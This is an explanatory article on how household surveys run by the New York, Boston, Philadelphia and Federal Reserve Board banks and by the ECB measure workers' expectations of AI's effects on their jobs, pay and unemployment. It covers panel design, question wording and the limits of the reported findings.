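# Household surveys of what workers expect AI to do to their jobs and income

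## How household panels ask about the future

A household expectations survey collects people's views on what will happen to their jobs, their income, prices and the wider economy. Central banks run several of the best-known ones, because expectations affect how much households spend and save and what pay they ask for. Statistical agencies, polling organisations and academics run others. As generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) spread through workplaces, many of these bodies added expectation questions about it, such as whether respondents think they will lose their jobs to it, whether it will change their pay and whether it will raise unemployment.

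### Why ask, when the outcome will be known later

Payroll and unemployment records are better evidence of job loss than forecasts are, but they don't show what people expected, and people act on their expectations. Two accountants might earn the same salary and both keep their jobs for the next year. One is sure her firm will replace her with software, so she cancels a holiday and spends her evenings on a nursing course. The other never thinks about it. Their employment records would be identical and wouldn't explain why one of them cut her spending. Economists call her reaction precautionary saving, which means saving more because future income has become less certain. It can affect everyone who might lose a job, not only those who do.

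The Minneapolis Fed's *To identify true sources of employment and income risk, ask workers* (2026) describes another gap in pay records, which show the job a person took but not the offers she turned down. The economists Orazio Attanasio, Mariacristina De Nardi and their co-authors therefore used workers' own expectations from a monthly survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank). They found a much smaller role than earlier research had for "productivity shocks", events such as a new technology, an illness or a birth that change how much someone produces in her current job. Skill and the fit between worker and job mattered more.

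De Nardi defends the method by saying, "What people think is how they act." That is a good reason to use beliefs to explain behaviour, but a weaker reason to trust them as forecasts. A worker who has never seen software take over a colleague's job may underestimate the chance that it will take over hers.

### Following people, or only the population

In a panel survey, researchers question the same people more than once. Members of a fixed panel answer until the survey ends or they drop out, so researchers can follow one person for many years. But members also age, leave and get practised at answering, and after five years those who remain may no longer resemble the country's population. A rotating panel reduces these problems by replacing a few members each month, after each has served a fixed period such as a year. Researchers can follow each person only for that period. In a repeated cross-section,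 researchers put the same questions to a new sample each time, which shows change in the population but not in any one person.

In a hypothetical town of 100 workers, each worker says in January and again in June whether they worry about losing their job.

| | Worried in June | Not worried in June | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried in January | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Not worried in January | 25 | 35 | 60 |
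| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Suppose 40 of a town's 100 workers worry about AI in January and 40 worry in June, but 25 have started worrying in between and 25 have stopped. Perhaps those who started work for firms that bought AI software in the spring, and those who stopped have moved to safer jobs. A repeated cross-section, which surveys a new sample each time, would show only the totals, so concern would appear flat. Only a panel, which interviews the same people each time, can show how many workers started worrying, stopped worrying, or did not change.

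Panels can also give a steadier trend than fresh samples. If a survey draws two separate random samples of 1,000 people and the true share is 40 percent both times, the standard error of the measured change is about 2.2 percentage points. If the same 1,000 people answer twice and only one in ten changes their answer, the standard error falls to about 1 point. In the invented town, where half of them change their answer, the gain disappears. A panel therefore steadies the trend when people's views are stable, but views on AI and work may not be.

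### Ways to put the question

The simplest questions ask whether things will get better, stay the same or get worse. Near the start of its monthly questionnaire, the New York Fed asks whether the respondent's family will be financially better or worse off in 12 months, with five answers from "much worse off" to "much better off". The question is easy to answer, but the responses don't show how much worse "somewhat worse" is.

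Pollsters often ask people whether they strongly agree, agree, disagree, or strongly disagree with a statement such as "AI threatens my job". The answer mixes how likely a person thinks the event is with how strongly she feels about it. A nurse who sees a 5 percent risk and dreads it could give the same answer as a salesman who sees a 60 percent risk but already has another job lined up. Verbal likelihood scales ("very likely", "fairly likely", "not too likely") remove some of the effect of feelings, but people may mean different things by "fairly likely", and the same person may mean different things from one month to the next.

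A percent-chance question asks respondents for a subjective probability, their own estimate from 0 to 100 percent that an event will occur. Economists, led by Charles Manski, began using these questions in the 1990s. *An Overview of the Survey of Consumer Expectations* (Armantier, Topa and colleagues, 2017), written by the New York Fed economists who designed the survey, reports that people are able and willing to answer in this form, that their answers are comparable with one another, and that these answers predict outcomes better than verbal ones do. Researchers can also compare the average answer directly with the share of people to whom the event happened, since both are percentages.

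Before the first question that asks for a percent chance, the New York Fed tells respondents that 2 or 5 percent may mean "almost no chance", 18 percent "not much chance", and 47 or 52 percent a "pretty even chance". Respondents type a number or click on a sliding scale, which shows no marker until they click, so that a starting position cannot pull their answer towards it. New members also take a short test of numeracy and financial knowledge. One question is how many people in 1,000 would get a disease if the chance of getting it is 10 percent.

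For amounts such as pay, the bank asks first for a direction and then for a percentage. It deliberately leaves out "stay the same" because many people picked that option in trials, and a substantial proportion of them, when questioned further, expected a change of more than half a percent. Anyone who does expect no change can enter zero. The bank then asks for the percent chance that earnings will land in each of ten ranges, from a fall of 12 percent or more to a rise of 12 percent or more, with the chances adding up to 100. Two workers who both expect a 3 percent raise can give very different answers to this question if one of them also sees a one-in-five chance of a deep cut.

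### The New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations

The New York Fed's survey began in June 2013, and about 1,300 household heads answer it online each month. It is a rotating panel in which each person serves for up to 12 months, with roughly equal numbers joining and leaving every month. This lets the Fed observe how the same person's views change over periods shorter than a year.

The New York Fed recruits its household panel through the Conference Board, a business research group, according to Armantier and colleagues. The Conference Board mails a questionnaire each month to a new random sample of US addresses. At the end, it asks whether the reader has internet access and email and would like to join a paid monthly survey. Between October 2013 and September 2015, about 41 percent of those who returned the questionnaire qualified and said yes. The New York Fed invites some 300 of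 these volunteers a month, and about half complete a first survey. Those who don't are not invited again, and members who miss three months in a row are dropped. Of those who joined in 2014, 58 percent completed all twelve monthly surveys.

This is a probability-based sample, drawn at random from the population with known chances of selection, but the people in it have volunteered more than once. The bank invites more people from groups that tend to refuse and weights the answers to match the population, though weights cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured. The people who joined had answered the Conference Board's standard questions on jobs and business conditions much as its other respondents had, which is reassuring.

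A less obvious limit is that the survey's respondents are household heads, defined as people who own, are buying or rent their home. A 23-year-old in her first office job who lives with her parents will usually not qualify. People under 30 made up about 12 percent of respondents in that early period.

Three of the standing questions matter most for work:

- **Job loss.** The percent chance that the respondent will lose her current job (her main one, if she has several) during the next 12 months. Only people who work for someone else receive this question, so the average rests on well under 1,300 answers.
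- **Job finding.** The respondent supposes that she loses that job this month, and gives the percent chance of finding another within three months that she would accept, considering the pay and type of work.
- **Earnings growth.** What she expects her pay to have done in 12 months if she is in the same job, at the same place, working the same hours. By construction this leaves out the pay cut that follows a layoff, which is the loss many people have in mind when they think about AI.

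The New York Fed supplements this core with special modules, which are blocks of extra questions on one subject. Some run on a regular cycle, such as the labour market module every four months, and others run only once. They go to the same sample, except for people taking the survey for the first time that month. The AI questions have been one-off additions. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, lists one set from February 2024 and another from November 2025. Because people can stay in the panel for only 12 months, nobody can have answered both sets, so for AI the panel works as a repeated cross-section.

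### The latest readings

In November 2026, the average chance workers gave of losing their job within a year rose 1.5 percentage points to 15.4 percent, the highest since March 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Household Inflation Expectations Cool as Perceived Job-Loss Risk Rises* (2026). This figure is an average of individual estimates, not the share of workers who expect to lose their job. It would be about the same if everyone answered 15 percent or if one worker in seven were certain of losing their job and the rest saw no risk.

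A one-month rise is weak evidence of a trend. YCharts' *US Job Separation Expectations* shows a similar rise a year earlier, from 13.8 percent in November 2025 to 15.2 percent in December, but the figure was back at 13.8 percent by February 2026. The average since the survey began is a little over 14 percent, so workers' fear of losing their jobs is only somewhat above normal.

Their confidence about finding another one is a different matter. In November it stood at 46.6 percent. That is better than the 43.1 percent of December 2025, but YCharts' *US Job Finding Expectations* puts the long-run average at about 54 percent. American workers rate the risk of dismissal much as they usually have and expect a harder time afterwards. On pay, the New York Fed's *Medium-Term Inflation Expectations Tick Down; Unemployment Expectations Deteriorate* (2026) gives median expected earnings growth of 2.9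 percent for August, against an average of 2.6 percent over the previous 12 months. (The bank reports medians for open-ended amounts, where a few wild answers could drag a mean about, and means for percent chances, which cannot go below 0 or above 100.)

None of these questions mentions AI, so the answers mix any fears workers have about it with the effects of interest rates, tariffs, a bad quarter at the firm and other influences.

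### What an AI question has to settle

A survey question about AI and work must specify whether it concerns the respondent's own job, her household's income, her industry, or the whole country, because expectations about these do not always move together. The New York Fed also asks for the chance that US unemployment will be higher in a year. In August 2026 that figure reached 44.4 percent, its highest since April 2020, while the average reported chance of losing one's own job fell. In November the national figure dropped by 3.5 points while the own-job figure rose. The levels are not comparable, since a rise of a tenth of a point in the unemployment rate would count as "higher", but the directions of change are. In both months, a pollster who asked only about the country would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what workers expected for their own jobs.

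A survey's designers must also choose how far ahead to ask. The New York Fed asks about work three months, four months and a year ahead and, for pay in the current job, ten years ahead. Many people worry about AI's effects over the long run, which favors a long horizon. But in a rotating panel, researchers can check a forecast only while the respondent is still taking part. Someone who gives a four-month forecast in her second month will still be there in her sixth, but someone who gives a 12-month forecast in her seventh month will leave before the year is up. Researchers can never check a five-year forecast in such a panel.

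Adding the phrase "due to AI" makes a survey question an attribution question, which asks respondents how much of an outcome AI will cause, as distinct from other causes. Imagine a copywriter whose agency has lost two clients and bought an AI writing tool. She may have a fair sense of her chance of being laid off, but how much of that chance comes from the tool is harder to know, and after the layoff her employer might not know either. Without the phrase, researchers can compare her answer with what happens to her, but they have to estimate AI's share some other way, for instance by comparing workers whose occupations have high and low exposure scores (estimates of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up).

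Two polls can therefore both be reported as showing that workers fear AI, even though their questions share almost no wording. They may also have recruited their respondents differently. *The Survey of Consumer Expectations* (van der Klaauw, 2025) lists Pew, Ipsos and NORC among the organisations that run probability-based online panels. Many cheaper polls use an opt-in sample of people who signed up to take online surveys, usually reweighted to resemble the population.

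Of the standing surveys below, the University of Michigan's is a hybrid that draws a fresh sample every month and reinterviews some respondents, according to *Survey of Consumers* on Dominic Ricottone's wiki.

| Survey | Who runs it | Sample | Are the same people followed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Consumer Expectations | New York Fed | About 1,300 US household heads a month | Yes, for up to 12 months |
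| Consumer Expectations Survey | European Central Bank | Around 10,000 households in its first six euro area countries | Yes, it is a panel |
| Surveys of Consumers | University of Michigan | New US sample each month | Some, after about 6 and 12 months |
| American Trends Panel | Pew Research Center | US adults, probability-based | Members answer many polls, though not always the same questions |

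## The New York Fed panel's questions on AI and job loss

The New York Fed's monthly questions don't cover AI, so its panel's views on AI and job loss come from special modules. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked the panel about AI in December 2024, as part of a module on side jobs and other informal work, and repeated the questions in December 2025. The New York Fed ran its own module in November 2025.

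The two Decembers form a repeated cross-section, since nobody stays in the panel long enough to have answered both times.

### Who counts as worried

The Boston Fed's module asks workers to rate their agreement with the statement "I am worried that I will lose my job due to ..." from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Bracha, Hagler and Tang, 2026) counts workers who answer 4 or 5 as worried and those who answer 1, 2 or 3 as not worried.

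Under this rule, a small change in workers' answers can cause a large change in the headline figure. Suppose that one year, 60 of 100 workers choose 1, 20 choose 2, 15 choose 3, three choose 4 and two choose 5. The next year, a new 100 workers give the same answers, except that ten choose 3 and eight choose 4. The share of worried workers, those who choose 4 or 5, doubles from 5 to 10 percent, while the average answer rises from 1.67 to 1.72. A reader who sees only the share can't tell this small shift from a much larger one.

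The statement also gives no time frame or probability, so a translator who expects to lose her work in eight years can agree with it as strongly as one who expects to lose it by summer. In December 2024, 5 percent of workers counted as worried. Bracha and Tang (2025), in *Shaping the Future of Work*, compared this with the University of Michigan's survey for the same month, in which 6 to 7 percent of respondents thought they would probably lose their job within five years for any reason. If all the worried workers thought they would probably lose their jobs to AI, it would have to account for most of the job loss that Americans expected, at a time when few firms had laid anyone off because of it. More likely, many of the worried workers put their chance well below half.

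The economists also report a broader measure, the share of workers who expect AI to cause any bad outcome at work, meaning losing the job, earning less or having to look for other work. Workers might look elsewhere because AI has opened up better jobs, so Bracha and colleagues count a job search only when the worker also doubts that she could adapt to AI, either on her own or with training. The 2025 brief used a looser rule that left training out. The December 2024 figure is about 11 percent under both rules.

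### The rise between the two Decembers

Between December 2024 and December 2025, the share of workers worried about losing their own job to AI rose from 5 percent to just over 10 percent. The share who expected any bad outcome from AI rose from about 11 percent to 18 percent. This broader group includes everyone worried about job loss, so that worry accounts for roughly five of the seven points. Fear of lower pay or a forced job search grew much less.

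The doubling is unlikely to be due to chance alone. *Appendix to Current Policy Perspectives 26-9*, which accompanies a second Boston Fed brief on the same module, reports 1,356 workers over both waves, 116 of them worried. With about 680 workers in each wave, the standard error of the change is about 1.4 percentage points before allowing for the survey's weights, which would increase it a little. The rise is more than three times that size.

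The extra worry may not all be about AI. A worker whose firm has just frozen hiring will more readily agree with any statement that begins "I am worried that I will lose my job", and workers did feel less secure in general. The average chance they gave of losing their job for any reason had jumped from 13.8 to 15.2 percent in the month before. The New York Fed's *Inflation Expectations Steady; Consumers Expect Worsening Financial Situations and Rising Medical Costs* (2025) describes the lower figure as the lowest since December 2024, so the general fear of job loss was at least 1.4 percentage points higher in the second December than in the first.

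But the workers who worried about AI differed from those whose outlook had worsened most. According to the New York Fed's *Labor Market Expectations Deteriorate as Job Finding Expectations Reach Series Low* (2026), confidence about finding a new job fell hardest that December among people over 60 and people with a high school education or less. The workers worried about AI were younger than average, at 41 against 45, and only 16 percent of them had stopped at high school, compared with 27 percent of all workers. If their worry were only general pessimism, they would probably have looked more like other workers. The AI question therefore seems to measure a separate concern, even if some ordinary job insecurity is mixed in.

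### Industry and education

Worry grew in nearly every industry, education level and age group, though starting levels differed widely. In December 2025 it was highest in consumer services (23 percent), which include finance, insurance, real estate and information work, followed by leisure services (21 percent) and firm services, or services to other businesses (15 percent). The shares in leisure and firm services had more than doubled in a year. Worry was lowest in educational services (2 percent) and in trade, manufacturing and transportation (3 percent).

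Leisure services is a surprising entry because it includes hotels and restaurants, where a chatbot can do little of the work, but it also includes the arts. In Bracha and Tang's finer breakdown of the December 2024 answers, 18 percent of workers in arts and entertainment were worried, the same share as in information and slightly below the 21 percent in administration, the highest of any industry. Illustrators and musicians may therefore account for much of the worry in leisure services. But these finer groups are tiny, so in an industry with 30 workers in the sample, one more worried person adds about 3 percentage points.

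Bracha and Tang compared workers' expectations with firms' plans to use more AI, as reported in a US Census Bureau survey of businesses. Across industries, firms' plans had a correlation of 0.77 with workers' expectations of becoming more productive, but only 0.37 with their worry about losing a job to AI. The weaker correlation could easily be chance, since two unrelated measures would produce one at least as strong 18 percent of the time. Workers appear to know where AI use is growing, but their fear of losing a job to it also depends on something else, perhaps on whether the tool does the part of the work they are paid for.

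In December 2024 no surveyed worker with a doctorate or a professional degree (the kind that doctors and lawyers hold) was worried about losing their job to AI. A year later 14 percent of doctorate holders and more than 11 percent of professional degree holders were. These two had also become the education groups most likely to expect at least one bad outcome. Boston Fed's *Worker survey*, the bank's summary for the public, presents this as the most striking shift in the results.

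It is also among the least reliable. Bracha and Tang had already warned that the sample includes few doctorate holders. If 20 of the 680 or so workers in a wave had doctorates, 14 percent would be about three people. The zero in 2024 doesn't necessarily mean that doctorate holders felt safe. If 5 percent of them nationally were worried that year, the same as other workers, a random sample of 20 would still have included no worried person more than a third of the time.

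Pooling the waves and using broader groups supports a safer conclusion, that worry about AI is more common among educated workers and those who use AI at work. Among the worried workers, 51 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, against 44 percent of all workers, and 41 percent used AI at work, against 32 percent. In *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, the brief on saving plans that includes the appendix, Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026) see this as consistent with anecdotes that AI has disrupted entry-level jobs most. That may be so, but the worried workers were 41 on average, which is old for entry-level workers, and nearly half had no bachelor's degree.

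### Their own job, their industry and the country

In December 2025, one worker in ten worried about losing their own job to AI, but 60 percent expected AI to cause layoffs or shrink the workforce in their industry. The gap was widest in trade, manufacturing and transportation, where 3 percent worried about their own job and 65 percent expected cuts in the industry. In educational services, the figures were 2 and 30 percent.

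Workers who expect AI to cause layoffs in their industry but don't expect to lose their own jobs are not necessarily fooling themselves. If all 500 employees of a freight company expect AI to eliminate ten of their jobs, each can reasonably put her own risk at 2 percent. The industry question counts any cut, however small, while the own-job question counts only people who feel strongly. To detect wishful thinking, the Boston Fed would have to ask workers how many jobs they expect the industry to lose and how likely they think they are to lose their own.

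Many workers also expected AI to create jobs in their industry, including 54 percent in firm services, 55 percent in leisure services and 37 percent in consumer services, the three industries where fear for one's own job was highest. Bracha and colleagues take the results as a sign that workers expect AI to restructure many jobs rather than eliminate human labour on a large scale. That is a fair reading, but the survey questions did not cover whether the new positions would outnumber the lost ones, or whether the people who lost jobs would fill them.

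The New York Fed's November 2025 module asked all respondents, including those without a job, how they expected AI to affect the national unemployment rate over the next 12 months. About 62 percent expected AI to raise it and around 11.6 percent expected AI to lower it, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026). The remaining quarter or so expected neither.

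In the same month, the panel's regular question produced an average chance of only 42.1 percent that unemployment would be higher in a year. This is consistent with the 62 percent result, which is a share of people and counts a respondent who leans slightly towards a rise the same as one who is certain. The AI question also concerns a single cause. A respondent who thinks AI will push unemployment up may still give a low chance that the rate will be higher, because she expects lower interest rates to push it down by more.

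Answers to the panel's regular questions, which don't mention AI, have since become more pessimistic. In October 2026, the average chance respondents gave of higher unemployment was the highest since April 2020, and workers' estimates of the chance of losing their own job also rose but stayed relatively low (Derby, 2026, *NY Fed survey finds Americans more worried over future jobless levels*).

Most members who answered the New York Fed's module in November 2025 were still on the panel when the Boston Fed's module went out in December. Researchers could match their answers, which the two banks already hold, to find out whether the people who expect AI to raise unemployment are the same people who fear for their own jobs. If the two groups barely overlap, expectations about national unemployment are a poor measure of how insecure workers feel.

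### Why workers in the middle worry most

Bracha and colleagues also asked whether workers who get more out of AI feel safer in their jobs. Either answer is plausible, because a worker who gets more done is worth more to her employer but has also seen how much of her work the software can do.

The economists asked employed people with some exposure to AI how much they agreed, again from 1 to 5, with another statement, "Since the introduction of AI, I feel more productive at work". For each answer, they estimated the chance that a worker worries about losing her job and the chance that she reports new and unmanageable expectations at work since AI arrived, holding constant her income, location, industry, age, education and gender.

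| Answer on feeling more productive | Share of sample | Chance of worry about job loss | Chance of unmanageable expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 47% | 6.4% | 2% |
| Neutral | 21% | 21.2% | 19% |
| Strongly agree | 6% | 6.1% | 9% |

Worry about job loss was low among workers who firmly denied any productivity gain from AI, more than three times as high among neutral workers, and low again among those who were sure they had gained. The remaining 26 percent, who mildly agreed or mildly disagreed, also worried more than the workers at either end. A researcher who checked only whether worry rises or falls with productivity could have found almost no relationship, because worry was nearly equal at the two ends.

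Bracha and colleagues explain the hump by how much of their work people have handed to AI. Workers who strongly disagree have handed over nothing, probably because AI is hard to fit into their roles, so they see no reason to think it will replace them. Neutral workers use AI for some tasks but have little extra output to show for it. Their employers may still expect more from them, and they feel they are falling behind. Workers who strongly agree have handed over the most. They spend the time they save on more valuable work, which benefits their employers, and they feel secure enough that they are also the most likely to ask for a raise.

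The explanation for the first group most needs checking, since some of those workers may feel safe only because AI hasn't reached them yet. In the New York Fed's module a month earlier, 37 percent of employed respondents said their workplace offered no AI tools, and another 11 percent said their employer prohibited them. A bookkeeper at a firm that bans chatbots may do work very well suited to AI. Her answers would place her among the secure workers until the firm changed its policy, and then her worry could rise quickly.

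The rest of the hump could be explained equally well by occupation, if the kind of job a person does determines both her productivity answer and her worry. For example, an insurance company might employ a claims clerk who checks decisions drafted by software and a sales agent who uses AI to write proposals. The clerk doesn't feel more productive, since the software does what she used to do, and she worries because the company will need fewer checkers. The agent closes more sales and isn't worried, because his customers want to deal with a person. The regression places both in the same industry and doesn't control for occupation. The occupation data exist, since Chapleau and colleagues controlled for occupation when they used the module to study saving.

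If Bracha and colleagues are right, helping the clerk get more out of the software would make her feel safer, so a manager who wants calmer staff should offer training. If her worry comes from the job itself, training might make her faster without easing her fear. She might even worry more, since the company needs fewer clerks when each one checks more claims.

A single wave of the survey can't distinguish between these accounts because each worker rates her productivity and her worry once, on the same day, and both accounts predict the same hump in those ratings. They differ only on what happens to a neutral worker who later becomes more productive, so researchers would have to question the same worker again. The second December survey doesn't help because it questioned different people. One wave also can't rule out that fear comes first and makes workers reluctant to credit the tool they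 think will replace them.

The right-hand side of the hump is also based on few people. Even if the regression pooled both waves, 6 percent of the sample would be at most about 80 workers, so the true figure behind the 6.1 percent could easily be 2 or 10 percent. Either would still be well below 21 percent, so the drop is probably real in this sample, but other surveys have found the opposite.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) draws on written answers from users of Claude, the company's chatbot. Among people whose work AI had sped up, those with larger speedups more often said that AI was replacing them or soon would. People whom AI had slowed down also felt more threatened, so the pattern is roughly U-shaped. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*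 that fear of losing a job to AI rises with weekly hours of use, even within broad occupational groups.

Neither result refutes the Boston Fed's. Anthropic's respondents were users of personal accounts who chose to answer, and the company didn't ask them directly how much faster they had become or whether their job was at risk, but used Claude to infer both from what they wrote. Hours of use also don't measure productivity. Still, a translator who finishes in half the time may well worry about finding enough work, even if she tells the Boston Fed that she feels more productive. Until another survey of all workers finds the same drop, employers shouldn't assume that productive users of AI feel secure.

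The New York Fed's panel could settle part of the question at little expense. If the Boston Fed asked both questions in December and again the following June, about half the December respondents would still be in the panel, and researchers could see whether neutral workers who had since become more productive were any less worried. Some respondents would also have changed jobs, which would help separate the effect of the occupation from that of the tool.

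## What the euro area panel and other official surveys found

The European Central Bank (ECB) has asked a much larger group of workers a broader question about technology. Its Consumer Expectations Survey, an online panel, now covers 11 euro area countries and gets responses from about 20,000 people each month, so the ECB can compare industries and age groups without relying on the very small samples behind some of the Boston Fed's figures.

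### The ECB's five-year question

In May 2024 the ECB asked workers whether "technological advancements" would affect their current job or employment prospects in the next five years. It gave AI, large language models (the software behind chatbots) and automation as examples. Dias Da Silva and Weißler (2025) report in *AI adoption and employment prospects* that, given three possible answers, 41 percent of workers chose a positive effect, 37 percent no effect and about 20 percent a negative effect.

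This question has a time frame, which the Boston Fed's statement about worry lacks, and it lets workers report positive as well as negative expectations. But each answer covers several things at once. The positive answer, for example, covers both higher productivity and better job prospects. A payroll clerk who expects software to double her output and her employer to need half as many clerks could honestly choose positive for the first reason or negative for the second, but she can choose only one.

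The negative answer is broad too. It includes a job becoming "less necessary", which is much less serious than losing it. A warehouse worker who expects robots to do the picking would also choose this answer, even if he had never thought about chatbots. The share of workers who expected to lose their job to AI was therefore probably well below 20 percent.

In the same survey, about a quarter of workers said they used AI at work, and nearly two-thirds of these users expected a positive effect. Since the overall figure was 41 percent, only about a third of non-users can have expected one. Dias Da Silva and Weißler suggest that familiarity reduces fear, but they also point out that people who already like AI are more likely to take it up. Their advice that training would improve workers' attitudes depends on the first explanation being true, and one wave of answers can't distinguish it from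 the second.

### Who expects harm

Positive answers were most common in the sectors that used AI most, led by financial and professional services, and least common in some that used it least, such as health care, trade and transport. Among occupations, managers stood out, with more than half expecting a positive effect. The share of negative answers hardly varied by sector.

If the negative answers mainly reflected AI, we would expect them to vary more between sectors. A bank clerk has more reason than a nurse to think a chatbot could do her work, so finance should have more worried workers than health care. Worry did vary a great deal between industries in the Boston Fed's module, which named AI and job loss. Perhaps the ECB's wording led workers in each sector to think of a different threat, such as self-driving trucks for lorry drivers and chatbots for bank clerks. Or some people in every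 sector may feel insecure and say so whatever the question is.

Dias Da Silva and Weißler found that workers who gave a negative answer also tended to see a higher risk of losing their job. They take this as confirmation that the risk of replacement could be a main reason for negative views. The same link would also appear if workers who already felt insecure in their jobs were more negative about technology as a result. For example, a hospital porter whose temporary contract ends in June may rate his chance of losing his job as high because of the contract, and that worry may also lead him to answer negatively about technology.

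### AI use doubled while optimism stayed flat

Sondermann returned to the subject in August 2026 with *AI adoption and the productivity promise*, a post on the ECB's blog written with António Dias Da Silva and Laura Lebastard. According to the newspaper Cyprus Mail, the share of workers using AI rose from 26 percent in 2024 to 41 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in 2026. The share who viewed AI positively fell from 43 percent in 2025 to 41 percent in 2026.

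The decline in optimism is small but probably real, since the standard error of the change would be about 0.7 points if 10,000 workers answered each year. It is more striking that optimism didn't grow. If two-thirds of users and one-third of non-users had still viewed AI positively, as in 2024, about half of all workers would have been positive by 2026, when 52 percent used it. That is 9 points more than the ECB found.

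So either the newer users were less enthusiastic than the early ones, or the early ones became less enthusiastic. The first seems likely, because someone who tried a chatbot in 2023 out of curiosity probably liked it more than an insurance clerk whose manager told her to start using one in 2026. The ECB could check by comparing the answers of people who responded in two successive years, since the published percentages don't track individuals.

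The 41 percent in 2024 and the 41 percent in 2026 may be answers to different ECB questions. Cyprus Mail gives the percentages without the wording, and "viewing the technology positively" could as easily mean a general opinion of AI as a five-year expectation for one's own job.

In the survey, 48.8 percent of workers said that they used AI and that it saved them time. That is more than nine in ten users, so disappointment with the tools doesn't seem to explain the flat trend. The median user saved three hours a week. Cyprus Mail reports that in most occupations, workers didn't regard the time savings as a threat to their jobs.

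The wider economy may also have contributed. The ECB's economists found that workers with negative views of AI also expected higher unemployment, worried more about losing their job and expected weaker growth in their income and spending. People who thought the labour market was getting worse were also more afraid of being replaced by AI. This supports the suspicion that the AI question partly measures general pessimism, and households had some reasons to be pessimistic in 2026. In April, employed respondents put their chance of losing their job for any reason at 8.8 percent, up from 8.2 percent in January, according to Cyprus Mail's *Consumer inflation perceptions jump while growth outlook weakens* (2026).

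### What workers expect in their own industry

The ECB also asks workers how far they expect AI to spread. A second blog post, *AI, jobs and prices* (2026) by Meyer, Dimitris Georgarakos and Geoff Kenny, covers the August 2026 wave. Employed people aged 18 to 64 expected 46 percent of workers in their industry to be using AI in five years, up from 34 percent in the survey a year earlier.

Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) presents this forecast as a sign that workers expect AI use to expand substantially. The forecast rose by 12 points in a year, but it is strangely low compared with current use. In the same wave, 44 percent of workers said they already used AI at least once a week, and 18 percent used it daily. The 52 percent in the earlier post also counts people who use it less often. Every worker belongs to some industry, so the average forecast should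 come close to the share of all workers who will use AI in 2031. Taken literally, workers expected almost no growth over five years, even though use had doubled in two years.

One explanation is that people don't see their colleagues using AI. An accountant who drafts her emails with a chatbot may not mention it, and a colleague who does the same may think he is the only one. If so, workers underestimate how far AI has already spread, and may also underestimate what it could do to their jobs.

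Another possible explanation is that people who answer surveys online use AI more than others, as Dias Da Silva and Weißler warned about the 2024 figures. Respondents could then be right about their industries but use AI more than is typical in them. Asking how many of their colleagues use AI today would help to distinguish this from misjudgment. If the answers were far below the 44 percent who report using it weekly, the ECB would at least know that workers misjudge AI's current use as well as its future.

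The August wave also covered what consumers, including those without a job, expect AI to bring. About half expected it to save them time in everyday activities or help them find lower prices, according to iefimerida's *ΕΚΤ* (2026), a Greek news report. More people thought job losses likely than thought higher incomes or better career opportunities likely. This is not necessarily a reversal of 2024, when workers who expected a good effect outnumbered those who expected a bad one by two to one. The 2024 question was about the respondent's own job, while iefimerida's phrase, "loss of jobs", could also refer to other people's.

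Business Quarter reports that people who saw AI as a threat to employment also supported regulating it more strongly. Support was strong among both frequent users and non-users.

### The Federal Reserve Board's annual survey

The US Federal Reserve Board has run its Survey of Household Economics and Decisionmaking every year since 2013. More than 12,000 people answered the October 2025 wave, the first to include questions about generative AI at work. The published AI results come only from that wave.

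One in four workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous month, according to the Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality*. Of those users, 81 percent agreed that it saves them time, 55 percent that it lets them do new tasks, and 52 percent that it improves the quality of their work. People with graduate degrees were more than four times as likely to use it at work as people with a high school diploma.

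The Board asked workers whether they thought AI would improve their career or replace their job. Fed Communities (2026) reports that workers were split, and that those in occupations that use AI heavily were more positive about their careers. According to The Washington Times (2026), AI users were more likely to expect career benefits than to fear replacement.

A worker can expect both of these outcomes or neither, so a "split" is harder to interpret than it sounds. A junior lawyer might expect AI to make her better at her job for three years and eliminate the job in the fourth, while a roofer might expect neither.

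Users' optimism could also come from the kind of work they do. Graduates use AI far more than other workers, so comparing users with non-users partly means comparing lawyers and engineers with cleaners and drivers.

In the same wave, 42 percent of respondents worried about finding or keeping a job, whatever the cause, a higher share than in 2024. Two months later, only about one worker in ten told the Boston Fed that they worried about losing their job to AI. The first question also covers people who are looking for work, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most Americans who are anxious about work are anxious about something other than AI.

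### What employed Americans told the Philadelphia Fed

The Philadelphia Fed asked about AI's current effects instead of its future ones in its quarterly Labor, Income, Finances, and Expectations (LIFE) Survey, conducted between December 23, 2025 and January 12, 2026. On a five-point scale, 2,632 employed adults rated how much they agreed that AI "is affecting my personal job and career opportunities" and that it "is affecting the job market overall".

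Tom Akana's *It's You, Not Me* (2026), an analysis for the Philadelphia Fed, reports that 27 percent of respondents agreed with the first statement and 47 percent disagreed, while 62.9 percent agreed with the second and 13 percent disagreed. About a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed with each statement.

Neither statement measures what workers expect, or whether they think the effect is good or bad. This matters especially for the first, where agreement shows only that someone has noticed AI. Top executives were among the few groups in which more people agreed than disagreed that AI was affecting their own careers. Some may have been thinking of a layoff, but it is at least as likely that others were thinking of a profitable new product or a promotion.

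Akana summarises each group's answers with a diffusion index, the percentage who agree minus the percentage who disagree. For all workers, the index was −20.0 on their own job and +49.9 on the job market. The index varied unexpectedly with age.

| Age | AI affects my job | AI affects the job market |
|---|---|---|
| 18–25 | −15.6 | +57.7 |
| 26–35 | −8.5 | +51.7 |
| 36–55 | −19.8 | +49.6 |
| 56–65 | −36.2 | +41.5 |
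| 66 or older | −40.2 | +45.3 |

Workers under 26 were the most convinced that AI was affecting the job market, but workers aged 26 to 35 came closer to agreeing that it was affecting them. This is possibly because many of the youngest workers have jobs in shops and restaurants, where AI has changed little, but read about graduate jobs disappearing. Only employed adults answered these statements, so the survey left out young people looking for their first job, who would know best if AI has made entry-level jobs harder to get. The phrase "career opportunities" also means little to someone about to retire, so the oldest workers may disagree with that statement regardless of how AI is affecting their firm.

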